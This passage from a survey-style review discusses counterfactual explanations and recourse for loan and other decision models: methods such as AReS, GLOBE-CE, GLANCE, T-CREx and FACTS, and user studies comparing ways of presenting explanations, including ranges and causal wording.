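Advice from robust methods is usually harder to follow because it requires larger changes. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, RobX required the largest changes of any method when its stability requirement was strict. On data about home-equity credit applications, these changes were 43 percent larger than under a milder requirement that was equally robust. A lender could therefore ask more of applicants than necessary without making the advice any safer. The benchmark didn't include boosted trees, so these results may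 not apply to a lender that uses them.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) measures robustness by training many plausible versions of the model and averaging their predictions for the counterfactual. Suppose the lender trains 20 versions, and 13 of them approve the applicant with savings of $10,000, while 19 approve with $12,000. If the lender wants at least 90 percent of the versions to approve, it should advise the applicant to save $8,000 more, for a total of $12,000, instead of $6,000 more.

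The lender could also honor the counterfactual after retraining its model, giving the loan to an applicant who has made the recommended change. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise to do so. The lender would then bear the risk of retraining, since it might have to lend to someone whom its new model classifies as a bad risk. It would probably want to put a time limit on the promise.

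### Changing the prediction but not the outcome

Advice can also cause the change in the model that makes the advice fail. König and colleagues describe a company that uses a model to choose applicants for software jobs. The model favors applicants who have a master's degree and those who often add code to GitHub, a website for sharing software. A degree teaches skills that the job requires, but a simple program can add code to GitHub every day. If many applicants use such a program, activity on GitHub will no longer indicate skill, and the next version of the model will not use it. The company will then again reject applicants who followed advice to add code more often.

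The same could happen with savings. Suppose that 100 borrowers have saved $10,000 on their own and 90 of them repay their loans. The lender then advises 100 refused applicants to reach the same amount. They borrow the money from relatives, but the lender's data doesn't include those debts, and only 60 of them repay the lender. Of the 200 people with savings of $10,000, 50 have defaulted, or 25 percent. If the lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 20 percent and the other features don't help distinguish the two groups, it will use its next model to refuse everyone with these savings, including people who saved the money themselves.

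König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it still works after the lender retrains its model on data from any number of people who followed it. They prove that advice is valid when knowing a person's action does not help predict the outcome once the new features are known. The borrowed savings do not meet this condition because, among people with $10,000, those who got there by following the advice are less likely to repay.

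They recommend a method called improvement-focused causal recourse, which looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

P(repayment | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *r*

Improvement-focused recourse differs from ordinary causal recourse only in requiring that the applicant become likely to repay, not just likely to be approved. In experiments, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse often gave advice that stopped working after the model was retrained, while improvement-focused recourse stayed valid in a wide range of settings. But the lender has to know what causes people to repay, which is harder to find out than what predicts it. If the lender is wrong about the causes, its advice can still fail.

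### What the change costs the applicant

The usual distance measure doesn't reflect effort, and Barocas and colleagues add that it can differ between lenders. With one lender's data, $5,000 of extra income might count the same as one more year in a job, while with a competitor's data the figure might be $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice.

Rudin argues that the most useful counterfactual is the change the applicant would find easiest to make. The lender doesn't know how hard each change would be for the applicant and would find it difficult to ask. The applicant may not know either, since a raise can turn out to be harder to get than it first seemed. This is a strong objection to giving everyone a single "best" counterfactual, but a weaker one to offering several and letting the applicant choose.

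A change can also affect more than the loan application. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance but learns that staying longer in their current job would help them get a loan. To give good advice, a lender would have to know about this person's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because explanations are meant to give people more control over their lives, but a lender could tailor them properly only by invading people's privacy.

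Offering many alternatives avoids some of these questions, but outsiders who collected enough of them could reconstruct a model that the lender wants to keep secret.

The outcome "approved" may not be specific enough, because approved loans can have different interest rates. Someone who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realize that a different change would lead to a cheaper one. The lender decides which change to explain, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it might choose the one that earns it more.

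### Lenders that plan for people's responses

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, study a lender that chooses its explanations for profit. The lender gives each refused applicant one counterfactual. Applicants follow it if the change raises their chance of approval by at least as much as the effort it takes, measured on the same scale. The lender knows this, so it recommends the change that leads to the highest probability of repayment among those the applicant would be willing to make. This may not be the easiest change for the applicant.

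To protect its model, the lender limits how many different counterfactuals it uses. Finding the most profitable set is NP-hard, but a program that repeatedly adds the counterfactual that raises profit most always achieves at least 63 percent of the maximum profit.

The lender can earn even more if it changes its decisions as well as its explanations. A small example from the paper's appendix has three groups of people:

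| Group | Share of people | Probability of repayment | Cost of becoming like group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0.4 |

The lender makes a profit on anyone whose probability of repayment is above 10 percent, so it could profitably approve everyone. Its average profit would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.44. But if it refuses groups B and C and advises them to become like group A, they will all do so, and its average profit will rise to 0.9. Nine out of ten people then have to make a burdensome change to get a loan that the lender could have given them at a profit without it. Each of them receives a true counterfactual but cannot tell from it that the lender refused them in order to make them change.

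The numbers in this example are extreme, but Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also tested their methods on about 1.3 million loans from Lending Club and 30,000 credit card accounts. The advice their methods chose gave the lender a higher calculated profit than the advice that was easiest to follow. In one case, the model gave a student an 84 percent probability of paying a credit card bill. The easiest advice was to reduce the bill by about $150 a month and cut the number of high-spending months in half a year from four to two, which would raise the probability to 87 percent. The lender's preferred advice was to reduce the bill by about $400 a month and have only one high-spending month, which would raise it to 89 percent.

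Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the more demanding advice is better for the student in the long run because it lowers the risk of default. That may be true of credit card debt, but the lender would choose the same advice even if it were false. A lender that chooses explanations for profit can also leave people out. On the credit card data, the chosen explanations favored customers aged 25 to 59, the largest age groups, and took no account of the potential of those over 60 to improve. Requiring some explanations for every age group spread the improvements more evenly.

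These profits depend on generous assumptions about how people respond. In the main experiments, a refused person would follow any advice that moved no feature by more than 50 percentile points, even if that meant going from the 30th percentile of income to the 80th. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also assume that people who change their features become as likely to repay as those who already had them. This assumption can fail, as with the applicants who borrowed their savings, and a lender that relied on it would overestimate both its profit and the benefit to the people it advised.

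## Counterfactual rules for whole groups

A manager deciding whether to adopt a credit model has to think about everyone it will refuse, and might want to know, for example, whether older applicants have to change more than younger ones to get a loan. The lender could compute a counterfactual for each of its 300 refused applicants, but the manager would struggle to find a pattern by reading them one at a time. Reading only a few could mislead the manager, as with the white law students whose counterfactuals never changed race even though the network used it.

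Averaging the changes that individuals need can mislead too. Suppose the black box would approve half of a group if they had $6,000 more in savings and the other half if they had $6,000 less debt. The average change is $3,000 more in savings and $3,000 less debt, which might not get anyone approved.

In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) search directly for a short set of rules that describe recourse for whole groups. They designed their method, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), for people who vet a model before it is used.

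### How AReS builds its rules

An AReS rule names a group, a condition and a changed version of that condition. For the lender, two rules might be:

- Among applicants under 40, if savings are under 10 and debt is 15 or more, keep savings the same and change debt to under 15.
- Among applicants of 60 or over, if debt is 5 or more, change it to under 5.

This is the two-level format of MUSE with a change in place of the label. Suppose the first rule applies to 100 refused applicants, of whom the black box would approve 85 after the change, and the second applies to 57, of whom it would approve 45. AReS then counts:

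| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect recourse | People whom the black box would still refuse after the change | 27 |
| Coverage | Refused people to whom at least one rule applies | 157 |
| Feature cost | Difficulty of changing the features, added up over the rules | 2 × the cost of debt |
| Size of change | Steps between bands or categories, added up over the rules | 2, if each rule lowers debt by one band |

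Apart from constants, AReS looks for the rules with the lowest value of

λ₁(incorrect recourse) − λ₂(coverage) + λ₃(feature cost) + λ₄(size of change)

Rawal and Lakkaraju limit the explanation's length instead of including it in this total. They allow at most 20 rules, 10 groups, and 7 requirements for a rule's group and condition together. As with MUSE, users can choose the features that define the groups, such as race or sex.

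AReS adds up the difficulty of the recommended changes over rules rather than over people. A difficult change therefore counts the same whether its rule applies to 5 applicants or 500, so the rules with the lowest total may not be the easiest for the average applicant to follow.

### Learning which features are hard to change

Experts would find it hard to put a number on the difficulty of raising one's income, but they can say whether it is harder than raising one's savings. AReS turns such comparisons into costs with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an expert considers feature *i* harder to change than feature *j* is

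*pᵢⱼ* = exp(*βᵢ*) / (exp(*βᵢ*) + exp(*βⱼ*))

Here *βᵢ* and *βⱼ* are the costs of the two features. If 80 of 100 experts say income is harder to change than savings, the cost of income is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

The experts' comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so costs of 1 for savings and 2.39 for income fit their answers as well as costs of 3 and 4.39. Changing savings and another equally easy feature has a lower total cost than changing income under the first pair (2 against 2.39), but a higher one under the second (6 against 4.39). Choosing between a rule that changes two easy features and one that changes a single harder feature therefore requires another assumption, about how high the costs are overall.

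In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the comparisons at random instead of asking experts. AReS had lower costs than the methods they compared it with, but these costs don't measure how hard its advice would be for real people to follow.

### The guarantee

AReS uses the same local search as MUSE, which is supposed to reach at least a fraction *ρ*, about 0.19, of the best possible total. Rawal and Lakkaraju derive from this that if every refused person has some recourse, AReS gives incorrect recourse to at most 1 − *ρ*, or about 81 percent, of them.

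Even this weak bound doesn't cover AReS as it was used. The proof assumes at most one rule and gives no weight to coverage or either cost term. Under those assumptions, an explanation with no rules would be perfect, because it never gives anyone incorrect recourse. With the actual limit of 20 rules, the same calculation allows 0.81 × 20, or about 16, incorrect recourses per refused person, which rules out almost nothing. The limit on the number of groups also has the problem described for MUSE's limit on subspaces, so the theorem behind *ρ* doesn't apply, and the case for AReS has to come from experiments.

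### How often the recourse worked

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on 7,214 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,000 German loan applicants and 18,876 defendants in bail cases. They measured the success rate, which is the share of all people with an unfavorable prediction who would get a favorable one by following the rules. In the lender's example, the success rate is 130 of 300, or 43 percent, even though the two rules work for 83 percent of the people they apply to.

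| Black box | COMPAS | German credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-layer neural network | 99.4% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
| Boosted trees | 76.2% | 58.3% | 97.8% |
| Random forest | 72.4% | 39.9% | 97.1% |

The use of group rules does not fully explain the low figures. For the random forest on the credit data, the best of three methods that find recourse for each person separately had a success rate of only 31.3 percent. In every comparison, AReS had the highest success rate or came within one percentage point of it. But Rawal and Lakkaraju built and tested the rules on the same people, so success rates for new applicants might be lower.

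The success rates stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules, few enough for a manager to read. In one summary of a neural network for the credit data, the rule for men who were not foreign workers was to clear their critical loans. The rule for unmarried women without a house was to marry and own a house. This is poor advice for an applicant, but a manager could learn from it that the network's output for these women depends on marriage, home ownership or both.

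### Finding a planted racial bias

To test whether people could find discrimination with AReS, Rawal and Lakkaraju built a bail model in which white defendants had to change only one feature to get a favorable prediction and all other defendants had to change two. Some of the 21 participants saw AReS's rules for each racial group, and the others saw averages of individual recourses computed with the help of LIME. They later repeated the study with 36 other people, using a neural network and a logistic regression with racial biases.

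| Black box | People per method | Noticed the bias: AReS | Noticed the bias: averages | Described it correctly: AReS | Described it correctly: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of rules | 10 | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 9 | 88.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

The difference in the first row, nine people against two, is very unlikely to be chance. But the black box in that row was itself a two-level set of recourse rules, and AReS recovered it exactly, which would seldom be possible with a real black box. The study also compared this perfect summary with averages that were wrong and therefore misleading.

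For the logistic regression, people were no more likely to notice the bias with AReS than with the averages. This makes sense because LIME approximates the black box with a weighted sum, and a logistic regression already is one. The neural network is a fairer test. Eight people noticed its bias with AReS and four with the averages, but that difference could be chance.

All three models were biased, so someone who always suspected bias would have scored 100 percent for noticing it. The study therefore can't show how often AReS would lead a manager to suspect bias in a fair model.

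Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, found that people can misread AReS's rules even when the rules are correct. They recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and analyzed the answers of 16, eight for each of two methods. In one model, recourse was harder for men on average, but the rules made it look harder for women. A rule for women required three changes, while the matching rule for men required only two. However, 90 percent of the rejected women needed only one change, which was to get healthcare, while 90 percent of the rejected men already had healthcare and needed both changes in their rule.

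Seven of the eight people who saw AReS's rules reported a bias in recourse, but none described it correctly. With Ley and colleagues' method, which shows how many people need each change, seven of eight described the bias correctly. An AReS summary should therefore include the number of people each rule applies to. Rawal and Lakkaraju already recommend showing each rule's success rate. They regard AReS's findings as grounds for further investigation, not proof of discrimination.

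### One direction, many distances

A fixed change has to be large enough for the people who are furthest from approval, which makes it unnecessarily large for everyone else. GLOBE-CE, the method of Ley and colleagues, fixes only the direction of the change and lets the distance vary:

*x′* = *x* + *k* × *δ*

Here *δ* is the direction, which is the same for the whole group, and *k* is the smallest distance that gets person *x* approved.

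Suppose each step adds $1,000 to an applicant's savings and takes $1,000 off their debt, raising the lender's score for them by 15 points. An applicant who is 15 points short needs one step, the 32-year-old needs four to make up 60 points, and someone who is 150 points short needs ten. They need five steps on average, whereas a fixed change that worked for all three would require ten from each.

To find a direction, GLOBE-CE tries many random changes of equal size and keeps the one that gets the most people approved. It then scales this change up or down for each person. It can report a few directions instead of one. The manager sees the direction and the spread of distances, and can compare the distances for two groups.

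Categories such as type of account have no distances between them, but Ley and colleagues prove that a direction still amounts to a list of if-then rules, which grows as *k* increases. On the German credit data, changing account status to one particular category was enough to change the prediction for 81.2 percent of people. Adding rules about telephones and employment raised this to 93.9 percent, with an average change of 1.12 units, where one unit is a change of category or a move across a tenth of a numerical feature's range.

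GLOBE-CE's advantage over AReS was largest for numerical features. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with only numerical features, AReS found recourse for 2 to 5 percent of people in almost three hours, while GLOBE-CE found it for 58 to 100 percent in under five seconds. On the mostly categorical German credit data, AReS found recourse for 61 to 85 percent and GLOBE-CE for 82 to 95 percent.

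A year earlier, the same researchers had examined why AReS is slow in *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2022). Each rule combines three conditions, so 100 candidate conditions make up to a million combinations, compared with 20,000 candidate rules in the earlier example for MUSE. Numerical features make this worse because AReS divides them into bands. Wide bands lead to unrealistic recourse, and narrow ones add many more conditions. Within five minutes, their faster version, Fast AReS, matched the success rates that took AReS 45 minutes to reach on the German credit data and more than 18 hours on HELOC.

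### A few actions for clusters of people

GLOBE-CE's summary is short, but it doesn't give a short list of things to do, since everyone may need a different distance. Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, argue that converting its output into fixed actions could produce as many actions as there are people. Their own method finds a small number of actions, such as four, in three steps:

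1. It sorts the refused people into many small clusters and finds several different actions that would work for the average member of each.
2. It repeatedly merges the two clusters that are closest, counting both the similarity of the people and the similarity of their actions.
3. When only the desired number of clusters remains, it picks the action in each that works for the most members.

The second step can group people who differ in age and income but would all get approved by paying off debt. Grouping by features alone would separate these people and might assign one action to others who need different ones. GLANCE also has a tree version, in which a manager chooses the features that define the groups and each group gets one action. This version is easier to use for a policy because it is clear who belongs to which group.

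With four actions, the two versions found recourse for 94.6 to 100 percent of people in all 15 combinations of five datasets and three kinds of model. But the required changes can be unrealistic. For boosted trees on HELOC, their average size was 20 for the cluster version and 25 for the tree version, on a scale where crossing the entire range of one feature counts as 10. The GLOBE-CE experiments had treated 10 as the most that anyone could be expected to do.

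### Rules that describe where to end up

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents T-CREx, a method that describes target regions instead of changes. It fits a decision tree to the black box's outputs and looks for large regions where nearly everyone gets the desired output. In the main tests, a region had to contain at least 2 percent of cases, and at least 90 percent of those cases (99 percent in a stricter version) had to get that output.

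T-CREx then matches each refused person with the region that requires changing the fewest features or, if several tie, the one that contains the most people. A second set of rules, the metarules, describes who should aim for which region, so a new applicant can get an answer without a new search. *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has a similar aim but learns a formula that turns any member of a group into a counterfactual.

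In one example from US census data, the model predicted a low income for an unmarried 45-year-old who had no degree and worked 35 hours a week. For the model to predict a high income, this person would have to be married and have at least a bachelor's degree. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours a week. Unlike a single counterfactual, the metarules show how the advice changes with age. However, T-CREx can't exclude impossible changes, and on a diabetes dataset some of its rules required people to become younger.

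The 90 percent requirement also doesn't ensure that 90 percent of refused applicants who move into the region would be approved. Suppose 400 of the lender's applicants have savings of 10 or more, and the black box approves 370 of them, or 92.5 percent. Many of these people may also have high incomes. If a refused applicant with a low income raises their savings to 10, the black box may well refuse them again. AReS avoids this problem because it changes each refused person's record and runs the black box on the changed record.

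In Bewley and colleagues' tests on nine datasets, the stricter version's regions had the highest share of desired outputs on eight. T-CREx processed all the test cases in under five seconds, while AReS needed almost a minute per case on HELOC. But the tests measured the black box's outputs for people already in the regions, not for refused people who moved there.

### The CEL comparison

The CEL benchmark compared these methods by how often their altered cases got the desired prediction. On Adult, the US census dataset, AReS succeeded in only 17 percent of cases. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE had perfect or nearly perfect success rates across the datasets.

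This comparison was uneven. Furman and colleagues describe AReS as looking for "a single universal fixed change", although it was designed to give up to 20 rules for up to 10 groups. They don't report in the main text how many rules they allowed. If they allowed only one, they tested AReS without the multiple rules that make it useful. GLOBE-CE also had to work for the whole population, but it could vary the distance for each person.

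GLANCE is a closer comparison because Furman and colleagues ran it with a single group. Its success suggests that one action can work for nearly everyone if it is large enough, and its altered cases were indeed farther from the originals. AReS's altered cases were closer when its rules worked. AReS considers how difficult changes are when choosing rules, while GLANCE makes its final choice by success rate alone.

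In a second comparison, Kavouras and colleagues limited every method to four actions. Fast AReS again did badly, finding recourse for only 6 to 12 percent of people in the Adult dataset, at an average cost of 1. But four rules are also fewer than the 10 to 15 that AReS needed in its original tests. AReS clearly does badly on Adult with very few rules, but neither comparison shows how it would do there with 20. The HELOC results are stronger evidence against using AReS for a lender whose data are mostly numerical.

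CEL also compared GLANCE and T-CREx as methods for separate groups. When T-CREx worked, its altered cases were more realistic and closer to the originals than GLANCE's. But it succeeded much less often, possibly because people who move into a region differ from those who were already there.

### Auditing the fairness of recourse

A model can refuse two groups equally often and still make it harder for one of them to reverse a refusal. The usual measure is each group's average cost of recourse. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows that this average can identify the wrong group as the disadvantaged one.

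In the paper's example, a company's model turns down five employees of each of two races for promotion. The average cost of recourse is 2.0 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, which suggests a bias against the second. But one person of the second race has a cost of 6, and the other four have costs of at most 2. If a cost above 2 is unrealistic, 80 percent of the second race can get promoted but only 60 percent of the first, so the bias is now against the first.

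An auditor also has to decide who will make the change. If individuals act for themselves, each can choose the action that takes the least effort. If the company pays for one training program for everyone, the auditor needs to know how many people in each group it would help. Kavouras and colleagues define several measures for both situations, some of which don't require estimating how much effort an action takes.

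The program FACTS looks for groups defined by ordinary features, such as married clerical workers with full-time jobs, and compares how well the same actions work for the men and women in each. Everyone in a group starts with the same values for the features that define it, and the actions change only those features. A mistaken estimate of how hard an action is therefore affects men and women equally.

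FACTS was tested on a logistic regression model trained on the Adult dataset. Among people aged 41 to 50 in sales, changing to a managerial job would give about 40 percent of the men a high-income prediction, but no action would do so for even 10 percent of the women. This group ranked as the most unfair to women when an action had to work for at least 30 percent of people. When the threshold was 70 percent, it counted as fair because no action worked for that many people of either sex.

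A threshold can also exaggerate a difference. Among white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and did not live with family, marriage would change the prediction for 70.5 percent of the women, while no action would do so for at least 70 percent of the men. With the threshold at 70 percent, FACTS gave this group an infinite unfairness score, although the success rates for men and women differed by only 11 points. The group ranked 2,950th by that difference. An auditor should therefore look at the success rates and try several thresholds.

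FACTS ranked more than 10,000 groups in this test, and some contained only about 1 percent of the people with unfavorable predictions. With so many small groups, a few large gaps will appear by chance, so an auditor should check any finding on new data.

### Group counterfactuals in a user test

Decision makers who handle many similar cases may also benefit from explanations that use the same target for all of them. This idea came from dairy farmers trying out a model that predicts udder infections. If the model predicts that five similar cows will fall ill, the farmer could get five counterfactuals with different cell counts, or all five could use the same count. The farmers expected to learn more about the herd from counterfactuals that share a count.

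Warren, Keane and colleagues tested this with 207 members of the public in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023). Participants guessed whether a model would predict an income above or below $50,000 for each of 40 people. After each guess, they saw the model's answer and a counterfactual. They then guessed for 40 new people without any help. The same researchers presented user tests of the idea at a conference in *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (2024).

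| Explanations during training | Participants | Correct guesses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A separate counterfactual for each person | 68 | 81.6% |
| The same target values for each set of five similar people | 70 | 83.9% |
| The same, with a hint that the person belonged to a group | 69 | 83.2% |

The evidence that group counterfactuals improve understanding is weaker than the "modest but definite improvements" Warren and colleagues conclude they produced. The main statistical test showed no difference between the three kinds of explanation. A separate test showed a trend toward higher accuracy from the first kind to the third, but average accuracy was slightly lower for the third than for the second. Participants already guessed about 80 percent correctly during training, which left little room for improvement.

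Accuracy across all participants rose from 79.5 percent in training to 82.9 percent afterwards. The explanations may not have caused this, because everyone also practiced and saw the right answers, and no group did the task without counterfactuals.

The order of the cases may matter more than the shared targets. During training, people tended to do better on a set when its five members appeared close together, and this pattern was clearest among those who got the hint. This result comes from only eight sets, but a lender or a farmer could easily try showing similar cases one after another.

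## How counterfactuals are presented and what people understand

Once the lender has computed a counterfactual for the refused 32-year-old, it has to decide how to show it. The black box would have approved this applicant with a debt of $14,000 instead of $20,000. The lender could present this result in at least six ways:

| Format | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|
| Sentence | "With a debt of $14,000 instead of $20,000, you would have gotten the loan." |
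| Table | Age, income, savings and debt in two columns, one with the current values and one with the altered values |
| Range | "You would have gotten the loan with a debt of $8,000 to $14,000, savings of $4,000 to $7,000, an income of $48,000 to $60,000 and an age of 30 to 35." |
| Several options | "You would have gotten the loan with a debt of $14,000, or with savings of $10,000." |
| What-if tool | A form in which the applicant can change any value and see the model's output |
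| Text from a language model | "Your debt was high compared with your savings. Pay it down to $14,000 or less and we will approve your loan." |

The sentence is short because it leaves out everything that stays the same. An applicant who reads it may not realize that the model also uses age, or that the statement assumes savings of $4,000. The table includes these facts, so the applicant can also check them for typing errors.

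Like the explanation cards described earlier, the range leaves some room for error, but the lender can offer the range only if it knows that the model approves every combination inside.

With several options, the applicant can choose between saving and paying off debt. But the options don't show whether a mixture of the two would be enough, and the model might still reject someone with a debt of $17,000 and savings of $7,000. The applicant could try this mixture in a what-if tool, but would first have to think of it. A lender that wants to keep its model secret may also be unwilling to offer one.

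The language model's text is the most natural to read, but it contains three claims that the counterfactual doesn't support: that a debt below $14,000 would also lead to approval, that the lender's model compares debt with savings, and that the lender will approve a future application.

### Counterfactual and causal wording

The lender could also give a cause: "We refused the loan because your debt was $20,000." Psychologists have long studied how people understand causal and counterfactual statements, and *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reviews some of this work. In eye-tracking experiments, people who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several. This suggests that a counterfactual makes people think about more than one possibility, which may help them understand a decision but also takes more effort.

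Warren and colleagues tested whether counterfactual explanations help by showing 127 people an app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. The app used five features: drinks, body weight, time spent drinking, sex, and whether the driver had a full stomach. Participants guessed the app's answer for each of 40 drivers and then saw the right answer. One group also read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the third read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then guessed for 40 new drivers without help.

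| Explanation | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The percentages cover both halves of the experiment. Half of the drivers were over the limit, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. No group did much better than that. The counterfactual group's 4.6-point lead over the outcome-only group is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 2.2-point lead over the causal group could easily be.

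People liked and trusted the counterfactuals clearly more than the causal explanations, but the counterfactuals didn't reliably help them predict the app's output any better. A lender that compared the two wordings in a satisfaction survey would therefore conclude that counterfactuals explain its model much better, and this experiment gives little support for that. Ratings for counterfactuals were also not reliably higher than ratings for the bare outcome, so the clearest result is that people disliked the causal explanations.

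The experiment also varied the information people received, as well as the wording. The sentence about 3 units contains a fact about the app that the causal sentence lacks, namely that 3 units would have put John under the limit. Even with this extra fact, people's predictions were at most slightly better.

The kind of feature made more difference. Between the first and second halves, people improved at judging cases by sex and by stomach fullness, which each had two possible values. They didn't improve for drinks, weight or time, and the last two had dozens of values. All four of the lender's features are numbers, so its applicants may learn less than the averages in the table suggest. Warren and colleagues propose that advice to improve a credit score from "bad" to "good" may be easier to understand than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6, but then the applicant wouldn't know how far the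 score has to rise.

Ratings can also fail to reflect a difference in learning. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) compared two kinds of counterfactual as feedback in an abstract task. One kind was as close as possible to the original case, and the other had to resemble typical data. People learned better from the closest ones, but the two groups rated their understanding of the feedback almost equally, averaging 3.98 and 4.12.

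### Smart homes and offices

The wording people prefer also depends on what they want to do. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, studied homes and offices where fixed rules control the lights, doors and blinds. They showed 17 people six confusing scenes, such as a speaker playing for no obvious reason. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation.

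Participants preferred neither wording overall. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also last more often. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation, especially if the counterfactual named something they could do. For example, a person outside a locked meeting room can't act on a counterfactual saying that the door would be open if it were later in the day.

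Participants found the language of the causal explanations much clearer than that of the counterfactuals (an average rating of 4.24 against 2.94), but rated the usefulness of the content about the same (3.53 against 3.65). Some of the difference in clarity may be due to the template that produced the counterfactuals. In one, the blinds would be all the way down "if the plant lights were not off", where a person would probably have written "if the plant lights were on".

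Trapp and colleagues recruited a small sample through personal contacts. They measured preferences but did not test whether participants could predict what the system would do. The results still suggest that a lender could reasonably give loan officers and applicants different explanations. A loan officer with a queue of applicants may prefer a short reason, while a refused applicant who wants to reapply has more use for a counterfactual.

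### Ranges in place of single values

A counterfactual with single values gives almost no information about other cases, as the earlier theorem showed. Ranges should therefore help people judge cases that don't match the counterfactual exactly. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested this with 252 US adults who played the part of refused loan applicants.

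The black box was a random forest that used the incomes of the applicant and a coapplicant, the size of the loan and its term. Each participant saw explanations for 12 refusals, either with a single value for each feature or with a range. A program had made sure that the random forest would approve every application whose values all fell within the ranges. The participants answered 12 questions of three types:

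- Which of three changes is most likely to lead to approval?
- Would the model approve this new application?
- Which feature of this approved application, if it changed a little, would most likely lead to a refusal?

People given ranges answered an average of 9.2 of the 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people given single values. The ranges group also rated its own understanding higher (18.3 out of 25, compared with 13.5) and reported more satisfaction and trust.

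This is a very large effect, but most of it probably comes from what the explanations contained. The explanation stayed on the screen during each question, so participants given ranges could often answer by checking whether a value fell inside them, while those given single values often had no way to be sure. The study shows that ordinary people can read ranges and apply them correctly, which is useful for someone planning to reapply. It doesn't show that they learned how the model works. It also doesn't show how much the single values helped, because every participant saw an explanation.

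The participants' descriptions fit this reading. Of the 125 people shown single values, 45 described judging an application by how close it came to the counterfactual. This is risky because an application can be very close and still fall just short of a threshold. Of the 127 people shown ranges, 59 described checking whether the application's values fell within them. Some of them assumed that an application meeting more of the ranges was more likely to succeed, although only meeting all of them guaranteed approval.

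VanNostrand and colleagues also compared presenting the same content as tables, sentences and number lines. They found no clear effect of format on the number of correct answers. People took 8.2 minutes on average with sentences, 7.0 with tables and 6.0 with number lines, but only the difference between sentences and number lines was statistically significant.

In their written answers, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why these particular values would change the model's decision. None of the formats solved this problem. Some counterfactuals required the applicant to ask for a larger loan, and a few people concluded that the lender must be "predatory" or "sketchy".

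### The house-price experiment

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges with single values in a harder test and included a group given no explanation. The researchers recruited 236 people online to estimate the prices of Dutch houses. The black box was a random forest with 10 features, including living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms.

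Each person was in one of four groups. The first saw no explanations, and the second saw SHAP scores for the features. The third saw a counterfactual with single values, which described how the house would have to differ for the predicted price to be €50,000 lower. The fourth saw a counterfactual with ranges, each covering a tenth of a feature's full span.

The experiment had three parts. For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction and its explanation, then estimated the true price. For the next 20, they saw only the house and guessed both the true price and the model's prediction. For the last 30, they chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own.

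| Task | Ranges compared with no explanation | SHAP scores and single values compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the price with the prediction in view | Smaller errors | No significant difference |
| Guessing the model's prediction | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choosing the model over oneself, all features visible | More often | No significant difference |
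| Choosing the model over oneself, three features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only ranges did significantly better than no explanation, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The tests therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types. On the first task, the estimated improvement was 0.16 standard deviations for ranges, 0.12 for single values and 0.10 for SHAP scores. The estimate for ranges was statistically significant and the one for single values narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), but they differ by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

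Röber and colleagues treat smaller errors on the first task as a sign that people understood the model better. But participants with ranges may simply have stayed closer to the model's prediction, which was on the screen. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model. This simpler explanation would also fit the greater willingness of participants with ranges to let the model decide in the third part. It leaves open whether such reliance is good for decisions.

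Guessing the model's prediction tests understanding more directly, and none of the explanations gave its group an advantage on this task. Participants guessed without an explanation in view, unlike those in the loan study. Together, the two experiments suggest that ranges help people while they can look at them, but give no evidence that people learn the model's general behavior from them.

### A second option, or a list of reasons

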